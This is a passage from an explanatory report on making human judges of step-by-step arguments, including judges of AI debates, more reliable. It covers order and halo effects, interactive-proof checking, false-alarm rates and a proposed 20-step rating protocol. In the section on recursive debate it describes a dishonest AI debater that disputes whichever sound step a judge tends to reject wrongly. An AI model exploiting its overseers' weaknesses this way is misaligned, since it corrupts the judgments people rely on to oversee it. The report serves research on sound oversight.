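| Zheng and colleagues | Reference solution and answer | Yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | Official solution | No |
| *Beyond the First Error* | Correct answer, AI ratings and reasons | No |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | AI assessments, sometimes an official solution | At the first fatal error |

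Stopping at the first error saves time, but it makes the labels poor evidence about order effects. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 5% error rate and 20 steps, the first error falls in steps 1 to 5 about twice as often as in steps 16 to 20. A dataset with many early errors and few late ones therefore doesn't show that raters became less careful as they read.

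The order of the questions on the form may matter too. The form for *MR-GSM8K* (2023) asks for a verdict on the whole solution and then for the first wrong step. Someone who has just written "incorrect" has to find a mistake, and may pick a step that is dubious but valid. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), the rating buttons for later steps were disabled once an annotator marked a step as wrong, so the verdict followed from the step ratings.

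Training AI graders on step labels can help them choose correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared a grader trained on step labels with one trained on final answers, using recent science and mathematics exam questions. Given 100 attempts at each question, the step-trained grader chose a correct solution 73% of the time and the other grader 64%, although their training sets also differed in size and content. On easier problems, Uesato and colleagues found hardly any difference in final answers (14.1% wrong with step labels, 14.8% without). Neither study compared the verdicts of people who had rated the steps with those of people who hadn't, so neither shows that rating steps makes a human judge more accurate.

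### Delaying the verdict in other fields

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before studying a case, such as the purchase of a company, the decision makers list the few assessments that the decision depends on. People then make each assessment separately, from the facts, without discussing whether to buy. The group reviews the assessments one by one. Its members discuss the decision, and draw on their intuition, only when all the assessments are complete.

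The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall impression. Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six ratings predicted recruits' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and that the final impression did about as well as the sum. This suggests that an overall judgment can be useful when it follows separate ratings, but the new interviews also asked different questions, which may explain much of the improvement.

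Research on hiring has the same limitation. Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier studies and estimated that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with job performance and unstructured ones 0.19. Structured interviewers usually ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a guide, so the benefit may have little to do with when they form an overall opinion. Hiring also differs from checking a proof in that a good score on one trait can make up for a poor score on another.

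Exam marking is a closer parallel to judging a doubtful step. Kahneman used to mark all of one student's essays before the next student's, and noticed that a good first essay made him more generous towards vague statements in the second. He switched to marking every student's first essay before reading anyone's second. His marks for the same student then varied more from essay to essay, and he felt less sure of them. The earlier consistency had been partly due to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

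Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013) tested for halo effects by showing university markers either a good or a poor oral presentation by a student. Markers who had seen the good one gave the same student's written work higher marks. The experiment confirms the halo effect but doesn't test whether marking question by question reduces it. Proofs also differ from exams because most steps rely on earlier ones. A rater who sees only step 12 needs to know what steps 1 to 11 established, but not how convincing they were.

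Linear sequential unmasking, a forensic procedure that Itiel Dror and colleagues described in 2015, controls when an examiner sees information. A fingerprint examiner marks and records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the first analysis within limits, but the original stays on file.

Ulery and colleagues (2015) asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark up prints before and during a comparison. In 90% of declared matches, the examiner had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since a second print can draw attention to a real detail. But in the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison, which nobody could have seen without a record of the first markup.

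The equivalent for AI arguments is to record a person's own rating before showing them an AI system's opinion. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) did this on a small scale by having raters explain a student's mistake in their own words before judging whether an AI system had described it correctly. AdvancedMathBench could have done the same by hiding the AI predictions until the annotator had recorded a first rating.

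### Judges who see only one part

A judge who has read only one step of an argument has little basis for leaning either way on the whole question, but many steps make little sense alone. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw a single step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

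Recursive debate is meant to select the right step for the judge to rule on. The debaters split a claim into smaller ones, then keep splitting whichever one they disagree about until it is small enough for a person to check, as in the prime-counting example from "AI safety via debate". The person's ruling on that claim decides the whole debate.

Because the judge makes only one ruling, errors don't accumulate as they do over 40 ratings. But the opponent chooses which step the judge rules on. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps on average, but would reject one particular step 20% of the time because it looks odd. A dishonest opponent who knows this will dispute that step, and the honest argument will lose 20% of the time. The method also fails if the honest debater can't tell which part of a long false argument is wrong, as in the obfuscated arguments problem.

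Zhang and colleagues keep a person in charge of the questions. In their protocol, an AI system makes a claim and the person asks for details that they can check, up to a fixed number of rounds. The person sets two error rates in advance. The first, δ, is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and the second, γ, is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true one. One failed check rejects the claim. Each passed check divides 1 by

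q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

and multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by the result. Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ.

If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.99, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.98, so it is about 15 after four passes and 30 after the fifth, when the person accepts. If the AI system always answers adequately, a true claim survives all five checks at least 95% of the time (0.99 to the power 5). Adding more checks would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

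This rule keeps the judge's impressions out of the decision, because a fluent answer gets no more credit than a clumsy one that passes the same check. Its weakness is the value of q. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by drawing one of its requirements at random. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, each draw has only a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the conflict. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 59 passed checks to get δ down to 5%, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements. The same is true of random checks on a 20-step proof with one bad step.

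Some problems have much better checks. To test whether two large matrices (tables of numbers) multiply to give a third, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. If the claimed product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. This check takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication.

| Way of checking the product | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
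|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication, once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks, same total effort | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Full multiplication, if it is half as demanding | 3.4% | 96.6% |

With targets of 5% for δ and 10% for γ, the first row fails and the second succeeds. But Zhang and colleagues assumed how mentally demanding each task is, and the third row shows the result when they halve the assumed demand of the full multiplication. Their simulations used AI systems on both sides, so they can't replace these assumptions with human data. Determining whether local checks beat one thorough reading would require measuring these values in people.

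### Balancing the order across judges

Experimenters can also balance order effects across judges so that they favour neither side overall. When debaters take simultaneous turns, an experimenter can show half of the judges each round's speeches in one order and the other half the reverse order. But simultaneous turns prevent the debaters from answering each other within a round, so both closing statements go unanswered.

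Suppose speaking first adds 10 percentage points to an answer's share of the verdicts, and 60% of judges would favour answer A if order had no effect. A then gets 70% of the verdicts when its speeches come first and 50% when they come second. The average is 60%, so the order effect cancels out. But order has changed the verdict of one judge in ten in each group, and nobody can tell which ones. An unbiased average is enough to compare two protocols, but not to decide whether to trust a single verdict.

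Requiring agreement between two judges who read opposite orders improves accuracy only slightly over requiring it between two who read the same order. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time when the true side speaks first and 55% when it speaks second, and their errors are otherwise independent. A pair who read opposite orders then agrees on 53% of debates and is right in 79% of those. A pair who read the same randomly chosen order agrees on 57% and is right in 77% of those. Disagreement between judges who read opposite orders is still a useful sign that a debate needs more judges.

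Averaging can also hide an effect that researchers want to study, as it may have done when Kenton and colleagues used both answer orders with AI judges. Researchers should therefore report results for each order as well as combined. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, proposes recording each speaker's position, every turn, and a final verdict with reasons. Such data could reveal an advantage for one position, but couldn't show where in the debate it arose without ratings of single turns.

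Step ratings allow finer balancing, because different raters can start at different points if each step comes with the statements it relies on. Four equal groups could begin a 20-step argument at steps 1, 6, 11 and 16, continuing from step 20 to step 1 where needed. Each step would then come equally often in every quarter of the session. Raters would still get tired, but tiredness and growing trust would no longer affect mainly the ratings of the last steps.

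### False alarms, and sound steps that miss the point

Rating many steps gives a judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging at least one of 40 sound steps is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13% per sound step. Real errors probably cluster, because some judges are stricter than others and some steps are harder to judge. At the same average error rate, clustering concentrates the false alarms in fewer arguments.

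Stopping at the first flag can conceal the problem. If the only real error is at step 30, a judge with the same 2% rate of false flags has a 44% chance of stopping at a sound step before reaching it. The judge would then correctly call the argument invalid, but for the wrong reason, and a study that scored only verdicts would count this as a success.

Judges who give probabilities face a similar choice about how to combine them. A judge who thinks each of 20 steps is 95% likely to be valid could report the minimum, 95%, or the product, 36%. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues because they only needed to rank solutions to the same problem. Their AI grader picked a right answer 77.6% of the time with the minimum and 78.2% with the product. But someone who accepts any argument that scores above 50% would accept the 20-step argument using the minimum and reject it using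 the product.

The opposite failure is an argument whose steps are all correct but don't establish the conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied AI solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut. In one, the model had to identify a thallium salt from the clue that it was 81% metal. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the figure fitted. The calculation was right, but the model hadn't ruled out the rival salts because it never calculated their figures.

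Ren and colleagues ran an AI step checker on 109 shortcut solutions and 117 honest ones. It passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions for small slips. They put its precision at detecting shortcuts at about 42%, so most of its flags fell on honest solutions. The two rates imply a precision of about 60% in the test sample, but the lower figure would fit a collection in which about 31% of solutions were shortcuts, close to the 33% they found on hard problems. Either way, a shortcut was only 1.6 times as likely as an honest solution to be flagged. A human rater might do better, but would still be checking steps for errors rather than judging whether the solution was a shortcut.

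Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the judge wants to know. Another model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and did so by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. A judge who only wants to know whether the primes are right can multiply them and confirm that they are consecutive primes. In the thallium case, the judge would still need to ask whether the steps together exclude the other answers, because no rating of a single step can show that.

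### A worked protocol for a 20-step argument

The following protocol combines these ideas for an argument that can be divided into steps. Judges give their opinion on the conclusion only at the end.

1. An editor who won't judge the argument divides it into 20 steps and lists the earlier statements that each one relies on.
2. The organisers write down how they will combine the ratings, before anyone has rated anything.
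3. The judge sees one step at a time with the statements it relies on, and answers "If these are true, does this step follow?" with yes, no or can't tell, plus a sentence of explanation. The software then seals the rating. The judge sees no AI assessment and nobody else's ratings.
4. Two new raters check every step that didn't get a yes. The organisers mix each of these steps with three that did, so the raters can't tell which one is in doubt. The flag stands if at least one of the two also withholds a yes.
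5. The judge reads the whole argument and answers a separate question: if every step holds, has the argument established the answer to the original question?
6. The rule accepts the argument only if no flag stands and the answer in stage 5 is yes. The judge sees the rule's result, gives a verdict, and explains any departure from it.

The first stage can cause errors, because an editor who tidies a step may repair a mistake or introduce one. AI verification systems face the same risk. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof into separate modules and checks each one, so a module can pass even if the original text was wrong. The judge should therefore see the author's exact words beside the editor's list.

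The fourth stage deals with false alarms. The table assumes that each rater independently flags 2% of sound steps and 80% of bad ones, counting "can't tell" as a flag.

| Rule | Ratings needed for a sound argument | Sound arguments with a standing flag | Chance of catching a single bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, any flag stands | 20 | 33% | 80% |
| Two new raters check each flag, as above | About 23 | 1.6% | 77% |
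| Three raters on every step, majority decides | 60 | 2.3% | 90% |

Checking only the flagged steps removes nearly all the false alarms and takes about three extra ratings. It can't catch an error that the first judge missed, so using three raters on every step may be justified when accepting a bad argument would be dangerous. In practice, raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult steps, which makes the last two rules less reliable than they appear in the table.

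In a hypothetical run, the judge answers "yes" to 18 steps, "no" to step 7 and "can't tell" to step 15. Both new raters accept step 7, so its flag is removed. One of them answers "no" to step 15, which claims that a property holds for all numbers after proving it only for even ones. That flag stays, so under the rule the argument fails. The judge may have been impressed by the first 14 steps, but that can no longer change the ratings or the rule. It can still affect the final verdict, which is why the judge has to explain any departure from the rule's result.

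Sealing doesn't stop judges from forming a leaning either. After 14 yeses in a row, most people will expect a fifteenth. The protocol only avoids asking judges to state that expectation, and it keeps a record that shows whether their ratings became more generous later on.

A comparison group that does everything except rate would show whether the ratings improve verdicts. Its members would see the same steps, in the same order and for the same time, and write a one-sentence paraphrase of each. They would then read the whole argument, answer the question in stage 5 and give a verdict. Without this group, the organisers could not tell whether an improvement came from the ratings or just from slower reading, which may explain the improvement among the students whom Selden and Selden questioned. Judges in both groups should give a first verdict before they learn the new raters' decisions or the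 rule's result. The organisers could then compare the rule's result with the judge's verdict, as Kahneman compared the sum of six ratings with the interviewer's late impression.

Half of the arguments would be sound, and each of the others would contain one planted error, at either step 4 or step 17. If rating the steps protects judges from their early impressions, it should help more with late errors than with early ones. About 350 verdicts in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Testing whether the benefit differs between early and late errors would take several times as many.

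The organisers should report separately how many bad arguments judges accept and how many sound ones they reject, because looking for faults 20 times may make people stricter, so that they catch more errors but also reject more sound arguments. At the rate in Hard2Verify, rating one 20-step argument takes more than five hours of expert time, so a trial of this size would probably have to start with much easier mathematics.
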